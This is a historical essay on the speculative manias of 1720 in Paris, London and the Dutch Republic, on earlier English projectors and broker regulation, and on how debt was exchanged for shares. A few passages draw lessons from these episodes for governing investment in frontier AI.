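# Early modern speculative manias and the governance of investment in frontier AI

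## Chartered companies and the crash of 1720

In 1719 and 1720 the price of company shares rose many times over in Paris, London and the cities of the Dutch Republic, and then collapsed. Historians call the French episode the Mississippi Bubble and the British one the South Sea Bubble, after the company at the centre of each. The Dutch called theirs the *windhandel*, or wind trade. *New Evidence on the First Financial Bubble* (Frehen, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst, 2009) treats the three together as the first global bubble in stock prices. In June 1720, while prices in London were still rising, Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted companies that had no charter from the state.

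In 2026 the stock market listings of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, revived the comparison between the speculation of 1720 and investment in AI.

### Shares, charters and annuities

A joint-stock company divides its capital into shares that investors can buy and sell. Each share entitles its owner to part of the profits, paid as a dividend. The owner cannot return the share to the company for a refund and can only sell it to someone else, so its price depends on what other people expect the company to earn.

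A charter was a grant by the Crown or Parliament that created a company and set its powers, often including a monopoly over some branch of trade. Merchants could also form an unincorporated company, which raised share capital without a charter, usually through partnership and trust deeds.

Companies of both kinds often sold new shares by subscription, with a small first payment and the rest due in instalments. In the Dutch companies of 1720, the first payment was between 1 and 10 per cent of the share's face value. Speculators liked this arrangement because a rise in the share price brought a much larger percentage gain on the money they had paid. In Paris in June 1719, for example, the Mississippi Company sold new shares to its existing shareholders at 550 livres (the French unit of account), with 50 livres due at once and the rest over 20 months. By the middle of July the shares traded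 at about 1,000 livres. A subscriber who still owed about 500 livres on each share therefore held a claim worth about 500 livres, ten times the first payment, although the share price had not doubled.

An annuity was the most common form of long-term government loan. The lender paid a lump sum and received yearly payments for life or forever. The lender could never demand the lump sum back, but the government could end the payments at any time by returning it. Velde (2003), in *Government Equity and Money*, traces this one-sided rule to the medieval Church's restrictions on loans. French law treated annuities as a kind of real estate, which made them slow and expensive to sell.

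Today "bubble" describes a price rise beyond what later earnings justify. In 1720 the word was also a name for any dubious company scheme, and the Bubble Act was named after these schemes.

### Why indebted states turned to companies

Louis XIV of France died in 1715, a year after the War of the Spanish Succession ended, and left debts of about 2.8 billion livres. Velde estimates that this roughly equaled the country's annual output. More than a third of the debt consisted of perpetual annuities. Another 830 million livres came from the sale of offices, government posts that buyers held as property and on which the crown paid interest as wages. Between 1689 and 1712 the crown created more than 3,000 such offices just to supervise the markets of Paris. Interest on the annuities and offices came to at least 86.5 million livres a year, but after its other spending the crown had only about 48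 million left to pay it.

Britain owed less, but its position was also awkward. Its debt was around £38 million in 1716, against a national output of around £60 million. In 1715 the government had a surplus of £2.5 million before interest, too little to cover the £3.2 million it owed in interest.

The regent who governed France for the child king Louis XV began with traditional measures. He cut the interest on annuities, forced holders of short-term debt to accept a smaller sum and raised money by recalling the coinage. These measures nearly balanced the budget, but they involved several partial defaults and weakened the army.

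A company offered another way out, because a government could reward its help with privileges such as monopolies, which cost the treasury nothing to create. In 1701 the French crown sold even the sole right to trade in snow and ice around Paris, for 10,000 livres a year. The right to a whole region's overseas trade could be worth far more, and a company might accept it in return for taking over part of the public debt. Creditors would then exchange their annuities for shares, in a debt-for-share conversion, and the state would owe its interest to one company, preferably at a lower rate. The creditors would receive an asset they could sell more easily, along with the hope of trading profits.

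Britain had already tried this on a smaller scale. In 1711 it created the South Sea Company, which issued shares to holders of about £9 million of government debt and collected 6 per cent annual interest from the state. The online history *south sea bubble* reports that creditors had exchanged 97 per cent of the short-term debt covered by the scheme by the end of that year. The charter also gave the company a monopoly of British trade with Spanish America. After the peace of 1713, this trade was mainly a contract to supply the Spanish colonies with 4,800 enslaved Africans a year. The company carried more than 34,000 people across the Atlantic but never made much money from it, and its dependable income was the interest from the government.

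### Paris, 1719 to 1720

John Law, the son of a Scottish goldsmith, had escaped from England after killing a man in a duel. He spent twenty years travelling Europe with a plan for a bank that would issue paper money. The regent let him open a private bank in Paris in May 1716. In August 1717 Law added a trading company with a monopoly over Louisiana, the French territory along the Mississippi, which then had a colonial population of about 500. The company had several official names but is usually called the Mississippi Company in English.

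Its first shares sold badly. Investors could pay the 500-livre price in government notes, which were worth much less than their face value, but the company still took until the end of 1718 to sell all the shares. That December, a share traded for about 180 livres.

During 1719 Law's company bought up the other French overseas trading companies, leased the royal mints and took over collecting most taxes. In late August it undertook to refinance the national debt. The share prices Velde reports follow these steps closely, rising from 500 livres on 10 May to about 1,000 in mid-July, 3,600 on 26 August, 5,350 on 9 September and about 10,000 in January 1720. On 5 January Law became minister of finance while still running the company.

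By then the company was buying its own shares to hold up the price. On 22 February Law ended this support, and within about a week the price fell from 9,925 livres to 8,500. On 5 March he reversed the decision and opened an office that would buy any share for 9,000 livres in banknotes. By late May the company had spent about 1.2 billion livres on 27 per cent of its own stock, and the quantity of banknotes had roughly doubled.

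On 21 May Law announced that the official price of shares would fall in stages to 5,000 livres and banknotes would lose half their face value. Public anger forced the government to withdraw the decree six days later, but confidence did not return. The bank suspended payment in coin on 17 July. Law left France in December.

### London, January to December 1720

In February 1720 Parliament approved the South Sea Company's proposal to take over a large part of the British national debt. Speculators had already begun moving money from Paris to London, according to Neal and Schubert (1985). In *The First Rational Bubbles*, they used twice-weekly exchange rates to work out when speculators shifted funds between countries. They date one move from Paris to London to late November 1719 and another to February, when Law briefly closed the market in shares.

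South Sea shares started 1720 at £128.5, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The directors attracted more buyers by letting them pay in instalments and lending them money on easy terms. *Newton and the South Sea Bubble*, by Newton and the Mint, gives prices of almost £350 at the end of April, nearly £600 at the end of May and £950 at the end of June. The boom extended beyond this company. Frehen and colleagues followed eight large London companies and found that each one's share price at least doubled at some point in the year.

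Share prices fell first at the Royal Exchange Assurance and the London Assurance, two insurers chartered under the Bubble Act. Their shares peaked on 15 August and lost about 30 per cent in a week. South Sea shares still fetched £775 on 31 August, but they began to crash on 8 September and stood at £290 on 1 October.

The South Sea Company survived the crash and continued, much reduced, until 1853. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko corrects the common errors that it was a fraud from the start and that it collapsed after the crash.

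### The Dutch boom

Dutch investors had followed the shares of both foreign companies in their newspapers, and their own market rose last. Part of the apparent delay comes from Britain's use of the Julian calendar, which ran eleven days behind the calendar used in Paris and Amsterdam. The London dates above follow the British calendar, and the Paris and Dutch dates follow the continental one. Even after correcting for this, Frehen and colleagues find that shares in the Dutch West India Company, which traded across the Atlantic, began to rise at least a month after those of its British counterparts. The Dutch shares climbed about sevenfold and peaked on 28 August, two days after the London insurers by the same calendar, at a time when letters between London and Amsterdam took three or four days.

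The Dutch episode was distinctive for its new companies. Rotterdam founded one in July to compete with the London insurers, and Gouda, Delft and Schiedam followed. Most of the others appeared in late September and early October, when prices in London were already collapsing. Each city launched one company, except Middelburg, which had two, and most of the companies proposed to deal in insurance as well as trade. The online survey *windhandel 1720* lists 38 companies, 24 of them with quoted prices.

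These shares rose far less than the British ones. Frehen and colleagues calculate an average gain of 127 per cent from lowest to highest price. Trading had almost ceased by the end of November, and in January 1721 the *Leydse Courant*, their source for prices, stopped printing share quotations. Many of the companies closed and returned their shareholders' money, but the Rotterdam insurer lasted into the modern era.

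### Why the price figures differ

Accounts of 1720 disagree about the peaks, which affects how large each boom looks. The level of the Paris peak is fairly settled at about 10,000 livres, but its date is not. Neal and Schubert put it in mid-November 1719 by the British calendar, or late November in Paris. Velde gives January 1720 in his longer study and late December 1719 in a shorter one, *Law's System*. The price may have reached that level more than once, since Neal and Schubert also describe a sharp drop soon after their November peak.

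The choice of starting point matters even more. The Mississippi share rose twentyfold if measured from its price of 500 livres in May 1719, and fortyfold if measured from its price of about 250 livres during 1718.

The peak price usually given for South Sea Company shares is £1,050. Frehen and colleagues take that number from an early twentieth-century historian, who reported it from *The Bubbler's Mirror*, a satirical print of 1721. EBSCO gives £1,000 in July, and other accounts give £950. *south sea bubble* explains that the July figure of £950 was a forward price, agreed for later delivery. The company had closed its share transfer books, so nobody could deliver a share at once. Buyers normally pay more when they can pay later, so a forward price probably overstates the cash price.

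Sources also differ on prices after the crash. The Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *John Law and the Mississippi Bubble* gives 1,000 livres for December 1720, while Velde gives about 300 for mid-November. Velde adjusts for changes in the silver content of the livre and for a merger of old shares into fewer new ones. By then, a French banknote bought only about a fifth of its face value in coin. The table uses Velde's prices for Paris. The London figures come from EBSCO and from Newton and the Mint, with the range of peaks described above. Frehen and colleagues report Dutch West India shares as percentage changes, so the table gives an index instead of a price.

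| Company | Start | Peak | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi Company (Paris) | 500 livres, May 1719 | about 10,000 livres, January 1720 | about 300 livres, adjusted, November 1720 |
| South Sea Company (London) | £128.5, January 1720 | £950 to £1,050, summer 1720 | £124, December 1720 |
| Dutch West India Company | 100, January 1720 | about 700, August 1720 | about 150, December 1720 |

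The £124 price for South Sea Company shares was probably a low point within the month, because Frehen and colleagues find that the shares ended 1720 about 45 per cent above their price at the start of the year.

### What could carry over to AI

The crash of 1720 is a useful comparison for AI investment only where a rush of money changes the behaviour of companies, officials or investors in the same way, whatever the company sells. Similar price charts are not enough, because they can have unrelated causes. No AI developer has offered to exchange its shares for a government's debt, so whatever in 1720 depended on that exchange has little bearing on 2026.

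Such a mechanism might work through safety, since managers who race rivals for investors' money may spend less on preventing harm to people outside the company. It might also work through political favour. A company that depends on charters and monopolies has good reason to court the people who grant them, and in January 1720 Law was both the head of the company and the minister in charge of the state's finances. Economists speak of regulatory capture when rules or their enforcement come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. The remaining effect to test is poor disclosure. Disclosure is the information that a company must or does give to investors or the public. Neal and Schubert point out that outsiders in the booms of 1719 and 1720 never knew how many shares the companies had issued, and without that number nobody could work out what one share was worth.

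The Bubble Act chartered two insurance companies and limited the chartering of competitors. Neal and Schubert argue that it restricted the use of joint-stock corporations in England until well into the nineteenth century. Licensing would make it illegal to train the most capable general AI models without an authority's approval, much as the Act required the state's permission to form a company. It therefore matters to anyone drafting such a rule whether the Act kept out bad schemes or mainly protected companies that already had charters.

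## Projectors and their schemes before 1720

The promoters who sold company shares in 1720 practised a trade that was more than a century old. Around 1600 the English began to call such promoters projectors, meaning people who promoted a new scheme and sought money or legal privileges for it. The scheme, called a project, might be a new industry, a navigable river, a tax or a plan to employ the poor. John Law's plan to refinance the French debt belonged to this tradition, as did the small companies that sought subscribers in London in the summer of 1720.

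Projectors had a bad name. Historians disagree about whether public distrust made their schemes better or merely prevented useful ones.

### How a project worked

A project began as a written proposal. According to Keller, McCormick and Whitmer (2025), in *Projects in the History of Knowledge*, the projector usually listed the money and effort he had already spent, briefly described the scheme, gave reasons to expect success and explained how the public or the state would gain. The reasons often included calculations or reports of trials. Projectors commonly promised to use something that was going to waste, such as empty land or people without work.

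The promise of public benefit mattered because projectors next asked the state for a privilege, usually letters patent, a royal grant of exclusive rights. Yamamoto's *Distrust, Innovations, and Public Service* (2009) dates the English use of patents for new industries to 1552, when the crown offered one to attract foreign glassmakers. In 1624 Parliament outlawed most monopolies but still allowed patents for inventions, as long as they did not harm the state or trade. Projectors who needed powers over land or a river sought an Act of Parliament, and those who wanted a permanent company sought a charter.

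The projector also had to raise money. For most of the seventeenth century he did this by persuading a few wealthy backers, and later increasingly by opening a subscription to the public. He then had to deliver what he had promised, and many failed.

Corlett (2019), reviewing Yamamoto's later book on projectors, describes a scheme that went through all these steps. In 1661 promoters brought a private bill into the House of Lords to make the River Stour, in the English Midlands, navigable for coal boats. Members of both houses feared the promoters would control the local coal supply. They amended the bill to prevent a monopoly, cap the price of coal and protect local cloth makers. The promoters won their powers, but backers delayed or withdrew their money, and the scheme only partly succeeded.

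The fear of monopoly had a long history. By the 1580s most patents went to courtiers as rewards. The holders often had nothing to do with making the product, but they used agents and informers to collect fines and drive out competitors. Some patents let the holder police a whole existing industry. The crown gained too, because projectors offered it fees or a share of their profits. In 1609 James I told Parliament that people who urged a king to exceed the law were "Projectors, Vipers, and Pests", but he and his son Charles I kept granting such patents.

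### Defoe on honest and dishonest projects

Daniel Defoe, later the author of *Robinson Crusoe*, was a merchant who went bankrupt in 1692. He wrote most of *An Essay upon Projects* soon afterwards and published it in 1697, calling his own time "the Projecting Age". He was not a neutral observer, since he ran a tile works and used the book to promote schemes of his own, including a pension office for the poor and a plan to put all the seamen in England on the king's payroll. He dedicated the book to Dalby Thomas, who promoted an aqueduct company and a fishery, but assured readers that Thomas did not deserve "the despicable title of a projector".

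Defoe traced the fashion for projects back to about 1680 and attributed much of its spread to one lucky voyage. William Phips brought home nearly £200,000 in silver from a Spanish ship that had sunk more than forty years earlier. Defoe put the odds against him at a hundred thousand to one, and wrote that if Phips had failed, his backers would have been ashamed to admit their part in the voyage. His success led many others to look for schemes, and several tried similar voyages without much luck.

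Defoe's dishonest or "mere" projector is a desperate man who dresses up some trifle as an invention, gets a patent for it and divides it into shares. He talks of profits of thousands or millions until other people buy the shares, then leaves them to carry on the scheme and quarrel over who was to blame. The honest projector gets his invention working by fair means, puts it into practice and lives on what it actually earns.

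Defoe distinguished honest projectors from cheats in two ways. An honest projector profits from the invention, whereas a cheat profits from selling shares in it, and an honest projector has something that works before he asks for money. Defoe turned the second difference into a warning sign for buyers, writing that in every suspicious scheme "your money to the author must go before the experiment". He did not rely on motive, since he accepted that honest projectors mainly wanted to enrich themselves, or on the odds of success, since he thought Phips's voyage foolhardy but not dishonest.

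Defoe's warning applies better to machines than to large undertakings. Nobody could test a river navigation or a treasure voyage without spending most of the money first, and if Phips's backers had followed the warning, they would have had to turn him away. Defoe also knew that honest projectors could lose. William Dockwra devised London's Penny Post, and the public used the service for some time before Parliament partly made up for the injury done to him.

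### Patents and shares in the 1690s

England was at war with France from 1689 to 1697, and both Defoe and his contemporary John Houghton blamed the war for the flood of projects. Defoe reported an estimate that French raiders had taken more than £15 million in ships and goods in the first two or three years, and he thought ruined merchants had turned to inventing projects to restore their fortunes. Houghton, who published a newsletter with tables of share prices, explained why people bought shares. Mitchell, in *The Extravagant Humour of Stock-Jobbing* (2012), quotes his argument that the war had blocked overseas trade and left people with idle money, which they put into shares because shares were easier to sell than land, houses or goods.

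Share ownership spread well beyond merchants. The East India Company had 1,196 shareholders in 1696. The 67 with titles made up less than 6 per cent of them but held 19 per cent of the capital.

The smaller companies were much riskier. Defoe had seen a one five-hundredth share in a venture sell for £100 and then fall to £12, £10, £9 and £8, until nobody would buy it. The first price valued the whole venture at £50,000 and the last at £4,000. He named linen manufacture, saltpetre works, copper mines and diving engines as examples, and admitted that he had once lost money to a seller of patents.

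The historian Christine MacLeod calls the patents of the early 1690s "a spectacular outburst". Corlett reports earlier peaks in the later 1630s and the 1670s. But public subscription was spreading by the 1690s, and it now let a patent holder divide the expected profits into shares and sell them to people who had never seen the invention.

MacLeod's *The 1690s Patents Boom* (1986) considers whether the boom came from invention or stock-jobbing, the contemporary word for dealing in shares for a quick profit. According to Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015), she concluded that patents were more probably an excuse for speculation in new companies than a real basis for their value. Patents could serve as an excuse because they gave inventions prestige as well as legal protection. A buyer might take the royal grant as a sign of quality, although the crown had not shown that the machine worked.

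Defoe wrote that stock-jobbing "nursed projecting", and that projecting in return found customers for stock-jobbing. Brokers earned their living from trading, so they needed new shares to trade, and projectors needed brokers to find buyers.

MacLeod's argument implies that the number of patents in a boom partly reflects the demand for shares. MacLeod's *Inventing the Industrial Revolution* (1988) extends the point to the period from 1660 to 1800, when people took out patents for many purposes besides protecting an invention. Even for the later Industrial Revolution, MacLeod and Nuvolari's *Patents and Industrialization* finds no agreement on whether patent systems encouraged inventors. But patents need not be an excuse for selling shares in every boom. Goetzmann cites research which found that shares in American companies with valuable patents gained more than others in the 1920s.

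### The broker law of 1697

Parliament responded in April 1697 with a law against the dealers. The official list of statutes calls it the *Brokers Act 1696*, after the parliamentary session in which it passed. In the act's opening lines, Parliament accused brokers and stock-jobbers of conspiring to raise or lower the prices of shares and government debt for their own profit.

From 1 May 1697 brokers in London needed a licence from the Lord Mayor and aldermen, who could license no more than 100 at a time. Each broker swore an oath, signed a bond for £500 and carried a silver medal to show to his clients. He had to enter every bargain in a register within three days, with the names of buyer and seller, and could charge no more than half of one per cent. If he bought shares for himself, he forfeited £200 and lost the right to trade for life. An unlicensed broker faced a £500 penalty, and if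 he had dealt in Bank of England stock or government securities he also had to stand in the pillory for an hour on each of three days.

Another clause cancelled most options, which are contracts that give the buyer the right to buy or sell a share later at an agreed price. The buyer pays a premium for this right and can profit from a large change in price while risking only that premium. Parliament voided any option not completed within three days and ordered sellers to return the premiums.

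Parliament's limit of 100 applied only to brokers, who made bargains for other people, although Mitchell describes it as a limit on stock-jobbers. Merchants did not need a licence to buy and sell shares on their own account, and many did so on the side. The day before the bill passed, a group of London merchants petitioned against it because they feared it would cancel the credit they had given customers during the coin shortage of 1696. It did not, because the final wording covered only contracts in which someone had paid a premium for the right to accept or refuse.

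The law also placed almost no restrictions on projectors. Its section on licences covered shares in companies that already had a charter or an Act of Parliament and did not mention unincorporated companies. No clause required a company to tell buyers what it owned or earned. Parliament had treated the problem as one of dishonest middlemen, although Defoe's mere projector did his damage before a broker was involved.

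The merchants expelled the stock-jobbers from the Royal Exchange in 1698, and the stock-jobbers moved to the coffee-houses and street of nearby Exchange Alley. In 1700 the City authorities banned them from the street as well, after shopkeepers complained that the crowds attracted pickpockets. Parliament renewed the broker law for another seven years from September 1700, in a clause of the *Exportation (No. 2) Act 1698*. Exchange Alley was still the centre of share trading in 1720.

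### How historians judge projects

Early twentieth-century historians gave opposite accounts of the role of projectors in the rise of capitalism. George Unwin thought that the Industrial Revolution would never have happened if the monopolies of Charles I had lasted. H. M. Robertson saw the projector as a founder of large-scale business.

Joan Thirsk changed the debate with *Economic Policy and Projects* (1978), which looked at what people in the countryside had produced. Many projects failed, but others established the manufacture of knitted stockings, pins, iron pots and glass bottles, goods that England had begun to export by the seventeenth century. The early statistician Gregory King estimated that new industrial crops, fruit and vegetables made up 9 per cent of farm output by the end of that century. Thirsk called the scandals "but the scum on the surface". Yamamoto's thesis accepts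 her economic case, which few historians dispute, but notes that others think she divides the period too neatly into a constructive phase before 1580 and a scandalous one afterwards.

If Thirsk is right, people distrusted projectors because of the abuses at court, and their distrust was a poor guide to the value of projects in general. An official who refused every projector would have blocked the stocking knitters as well as the courtiers' schemes.

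Maximillian Novak, editor of the collection *The Age of Projects* (2008), is more enthusiastic still. He acknowledges that the word had unpleasant associations, but defines the projector's spirit as a belief that human thought and action could change society, and calls it a vital force for change. Yamamoto objects that this definition is Novak's and not that of people at the time. It also leaves out that they distrusted projectors for using the language of public service to gain power over others.

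In *Towards a History of Projects* (2016), Vera Keller and Ted McCormick argue that attacks on projectors forced their defenders to explain how private profit could serve the public good. Writing with Kelly Whitmer in 2025, they are more critical of the projects themselves. They stress failure and coercion, and argue that projects often moved risk onto other people. The Royal African Company's project to produce indigo dye in West Africa, for example, used enslaved workers to process an Asian plant that was more noxious than the indigo local people already knew and preferred.

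If this account is right, distrust of projectors was too weak. Satirists laughed at projectors, but the projectors' claim to serve the public made them hard to oppose, and the people who bore the risk rarely had a say. Keller and colleagues go too far in writing that "projector" was never a term of praise. Defoe wrote of "the honest projector", and Yamamoto's thesis shows that Jonathan Swift, who mocked most projects, approved of a projector who worked on farming. By praising good projectors, critics could give other promoters a reason to follow their example.

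### How distrust changed projects

Yamamoto, in *Taming Capitalism before its Triumph* (2018), argues that distrust put pressure on projectors. Before the Civil War of the 1640s, projectors knew that people disliked them but could carry on because the crown could impose their schemes. The war made them a symbol of bad government, and afterwards a promoter who looked like a projector struggled to find supporters or money. Corlett's review stresses that this pressure was practical, since investors would not lend to someone they did not trust.

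One of Yamamoto's examples is Ralph Austen, who wanted England to plant more fruit trees. In the 1665 edition of his book, Austen cut the radical religious language of earlier versions to win approval from the Royal Society, the new scientific academy, but he still proposed legal penalties for people who refused to plant. John Beale, a member of the society, objected to the penalties and wanted landowners to copy successful planters by choice. Such criticism encouraged later projectors to appeal to consumers instead of asking the crown to compel people. In the case of the Stour, distrust led Parliament to cap the price of coal, which protected people outside the scheme.

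Distrust of projectors also discouraged people from proposing ideas. John Cary, a Bristol merchant, told his friend the philosopher John Locke that he had left some proposals on taxes and industry out of his 1695 essay on England's trade because they might earn him the name of projector. Historians cannot count the proposals that others kept to themselves, so they cannot say whether distrust prevented more bad schemes than good ones.

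Corlett doubts that the "taming" of projectors ever finished. As projectors stopped seeking monopolies, the public came to fear that they were selling worthless shares. Corlett also cites Mark Knights's research on corruption, which finds that the sale of public offices flourished after 1660 even though it too was controversial. Public hostility alone therefore does not explain why projectors changed. The deciding factor may have been their need for willing investors.

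A rule against speculation could also end a project by driving away the investors it needed. In 1702 promoters applied for a charter to supply the navy with pitch, tar and turpentine from North American forests, because war had made the usual Baltic supplies uncertain. The Board of Trade, which advised the crown on commerce, feared a stock-jobbing scheme and insisted that the first investors keep their shares for five years. William Wharton, the promoters' agent, offered instead to bar anyone who sold shares from buying more for a year. The Board refused. In August 1703 Wharton reported that several wealthy supporters had withdrawn, and the proposal then disappears from the records.

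Mitchell concludes that fear of stock-jobbing seems to have stopped the company. Wharton had an interest in blaming the rule, and some of the investors who left may have been the speculators the Board wanted to keep out. In 1697 Houghton had given another reason for their departure, asking who would buy a share that he could not sell even to save his life, his estate or his freedom. A five-year ban on sales kept out merchants who might need their money back as well as speculators who hoped to resell within weeks.

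## How debt was exchanged for shares in Paris and London

The projectors of the 1690s asked investors for cash. In 1719 and 1720 John Law's company in Paris and the South Sea Company in London also offered shares in exchange for government debt that people already held. This made the share price unusually important, because a company taking over a fixed amount of debt gave up fewer shares when each share was worth more.

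### The South Sea contract

The South Sea Company's proposal of 1720 covered about £31 million of government debt. Some of this debt was redeemable, meaning the government could repay it whenever it had the money. The rest was annuities that the government could not end without the holders' consent. Long annuities ran for 99 years and short ones for 32. Parliament could not make the holders give up a safe income, so the company had to offer them something they preferred.

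Parliament let the company create new stock in proportion to the debt it took in. It valued a long annuity at 20 years' purchase (20 times the yearly payment), so an annuity of £100 a year let the company create stock with a face value of £2,000. The government would pay the company 5 per cent a year on that £2,000 until 1727, which came to the same £100, and 4 per cent afterwards. The treasury would save nothing on these annuities for seven years, but it would then owe a debt that it could repay or refinance. The company also promised the government a fee of up to about £7.5 million, besides what it secretly gave to ministers.

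The law fixed how much stock the company could create but not how much of it the annuity holders would receive. The company could sell the rest.

### A worked example

The market quoted South Sea stock at a price per £100 of face value. Suppose an investor exchanges £1,000 of government debt for stock worth £1,000 at the market price, and the company may create stock with a face value of £1,000 for that debt.

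| Share price | Investor receives (face value) | Company keeps (face value) | Company can sell this for |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £1,000 | nothing | nothing |
| £200 | £500 | £500 | £1,000 |
| £400 | £250 | £750 | £3,000 |

When the company exchanges debt of *D* at a share price of *P*, it can sell the surplus stock for *D* × (*P*/100 − 1). On £1,000 of debt, each £100 rise in the share price therefore brings the company another £1,000, while the investor still receives stock worth £1,000. If holders had converted all £31 million on these terms, the company would have needed a share price of about £124 just to pay the government's fee. Its shares began the year slightly higher, at £128.5.

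The surplus came from the people who bought at the high price. If the company had £1,000 of old stock, backed by £1,000 of government debt, before the exchange at £400, it would afterwards own £2,000 of debt and £3,000 in cash, shared among £2,000 of stock, or £250 for each £100 of face value. The old shareholders would have gained £150 on each £100 of stock, and the new ones, who had paid £400, would have lost the same amount. Archibald Hutcheson, a Member of Parliament, published similar calculations during the boom.

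Historians disagree about whether the company entered the scheme for this surplus. Kleer's *'The folly of particulars'* rejects the usual assumption that the company expected to profit from a rising share price, and argues that it wanted to dominate British banking. Even if Kleer is right, the company had to persuade the annuity holders to accept shares, and a higher share price let it offer them more.

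### The terms of May 1720

Many annuity holders signed up at South Sea House, the company's office, before they knew what they would receive. The directors settled the terms on 19 May and published them in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. For every £100 a year of long annuities, the holder would get stock with a face value of £700, plus £575 in bonds and cash. The directors valued the stock at £375 per £100 of face value, roughly that day's market price. At that price the stock was worth £2,625 and the whole package £3,200, or 32 times the annual payment ("32 years' purchase"). The company would also pay the holder a midsummer dividend of 10 per cent in stock.

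Holders of short annuities did less well. Tickets from a government lottery of 1710 had 23 years of payments left, and the company offered 17 times the annual payment for them. The directors treated holders as having accepted these terms unless they refused in writing by 25 May, six days after the directors' meeting.

Parliament had valued the same long annuity at only £2,000, so the offer looked generous. After giving the holder £700 of stock, the company still had £1,300 of its £2,000 stock allowance. At the share price of £375, this was worth £4,875, far more than the £575 the company owed the holder in bonds and cash. The company could not have made the offer at a share price below about £131, because even the full £2,000 of stock plus the £575 would have been worth less than the £3,200 offered.

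The long annuity holder's package, including the midsummer stock, was worth about £5,200 at the end of May, when shares stood near £600, and about £1,530 at the December price of £124. According to Neal and Schubert, two-thirds of annuity owners made the exchange as the directors improved the terms.

### How the company drew in buyers

The company also sold new stock for cash in four subscriptions. The dates and payment terms come from Neal and Schubert.

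| Subscription opened | First payment | Time to pay the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | one fifth | 16 months |
| 29 April | one tenth | 32 months |
| 17 June | one tenth | 54 months |
| 24 August | one fifth | 36 months |

The company sold stock by subscription in April, before the directors had set the terms for annuity holders, so it did not yet know how much stock the exchange would leave over.

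In June the South Sea Company offered £5 million of stock, at face value, for £1,000 per £100 share. Buyers promised to pay £50 million in total, not far short of Britain's yearly output, but had to pay only £5 million at once. Shea (2007), in *Financial market analysis can go mad*, shows that the subscription contracts included a default option, as was normal in the eighteenth century, so a subscriber could stop paying and give up the stock. Company records and pamphlets of the time show that people understood this.

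The small first payment therefore worked like the premium on an option. A June subscriber who had paid £100 had good reason to pay the other £900 only if the stock still seemed worth that much. The company could not count on the remaining £45 million unless the price stayed high.

The company also lent to buyers. For the June and August subscriptions, a buyer could borrow from the company up to the market value of the South Sea shares he already held. A buyer with £4,000 of stock could borrow £4,000 against it and buy the same amount again. His purchase would help to raise the price, and a higher price would let him borrow more. If the price then fell by half, his shares would only just cover the loan. The company was funding purchases of its own shares, as a chip maker today funds purchases of its own chips when it finances an AI developer that buys them.

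According to Neal and Schubert's summary, the historian P. G. M. Dickson found that the price rose in three spurts. Foreign speculators arriving from Paris were the main cause of the rise in the second half of March. In late May more Dutch investors joined in and the directors began lending against South Sea stock. The June rise followed an immense increase in lending, some of it against receipts for stock that subscribers had only partly paid for, and some against subscriptions made only by word of mouth.

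In the summer the company closed its transfer books, the registers in which it recorded changes of ownership. Shareholders who needed cash then had trouble selling at once, while buyers could still bid for later delivery, so for a time few sellers could test the high quoted price by demanding cash.

The company's banker was the Sword Blade bank, named after a sword-making company whose charter its owners had acquired. Like other banks of the period, it issued notes that it promised to redeem in coin. These notes could fund stock purchases as long as few holders asked for coin.

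### Law's bank and the tax leases

Law's Paris bank was a much stronger tool than the Sword Blade bank. At first it issued notes payable in a set number of silver coins. In October 1716 the regent ordered tax collectors throughout France to exchange the notes for coin on demand, so their offices served as hundreds of unpaid branches. From April 1717 people could also pay their taxes in notes. Velde finds that by December 1718 the bank had issued 39.5 million livres in notes and held about half that amount in coin.

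The regent then bought out the bank's shareholders and made it a royal bank, with Law still in charge. From January 1719 its new notes were payable in livres, not in a fixed weight of silver, and the crown could change the silver content of a livre by decree. Nobody outside the government now limited how many notes Law could issue.

Law's Mississippi Company had accepted 100 million livres of government notes as payment for its first shares. The crown owed it 4 million livres a year in interest on the notes but paid late. In August 1718 the company leased the state's tobacco monopoly for 4.02 million livres a year, so it could now withhold the rent to cover the interest. Law expected to earn 6 to 8 million from tobacco, so the lease might also bring a profit.

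A year later he applied this method to the whole national debt. On 27 August 1719 the company took over the General Farms, the lease under which private financiers collected most French indirect taxes, for 52 million livres a year. It also agreed to lend the crown 1,200 million livres at 3 per cent, a sum it soon raised to 1,600 million, so that the crown could pay off its old creditors. The interest came to 48 million a year, compared with the about 90 million a year the crown had owed those creditors. The company could deduct this interest from the 52 million it owed for the lease and pay the crown the remaining 4 million.

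### From bonds to shares in Paris

French creditors had less choice than British ones because their annuities allowed the crown to repay them at any time. Each received a draft on the company, payable in coin or banknotes. The company could not have paid them all in coin, because it now owed more than all the gold and silver money in France, about 1,200 million livres.

The company first planned to raise the money by selling bonds that paid 3 per cent. But its share price rose by almost half in the two weeks to 9 September, and two days later it asked permission to sell shares instead. In September and October it offered 300,000 shares at 5,000 livres each, for a total of 1,500 million livres, and it soon accepted only the creditors' drafts and other government debt as payment. At the May price of 500 livres, it would have needed to issue 3 million shares to take in the same debt. The high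 price helped Law, as it helped the South Sea directors, because the income was divided among fewer shares.

The exchange was a poor bargain for anyone who wanted income. Government debt paid about 4.5 per cent on average, or 225 livres a year on 5,000. Even the dividend Law announced in December 1719, at the height of the boom, was 200 livres a share. A creditor gave up a larger, fixed income for a smaller, uncertain one, and the main reason to accept was the hope that the share price would rise.

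Velde has tested whether 200 livres a share was realistic. Law later explained that he had divided revenues of 80 million livres among 400,000 shares, leaving out another 200,000 that belonged to the king or that the company held as security for loans. Velde's own estimate of the revenues is close to Law's, at 75.5 million, but divided among all 600,000 shares it comes to only about 125 livres each. In later decades, when the company was mainly a trading business, investors paid about 15 times its yearly dividend. At that rate, a share in Law's company was worth about 1,875 livres. It might have been worth about 5,000 if Law had brought French interest rates down to the Dutch level of 3 per cent. The official price reached 9,000, so Velde concludes that the shares were overvalued by a factor of between two and five.

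### Why an issuer manages its own price

Historians dispute whether Law meant to issue shares from the start. The French historian Edgar Faure thought that Law dropped a wise plan to sell bonds for a mad one to sell shares. Antoin Murphy, Law's biographer, reads the August decrees as describing shares all along. Velde, who sets out the disagreement, sides with Faure because one clause barred the company from paying off the new securities for 25 years, which makes sense for a bond but hardly for a share.

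If Faure and Velde are right, the company might have refinanced the debt without a very high share price by selling bonds, provided enough people had been willing to buy them. Bondholders would have received their 3 per cent whether the shares stood at 1,000 livres or 10,000. Once Law chose shares, he had to give creditors a reason to expect a profit.

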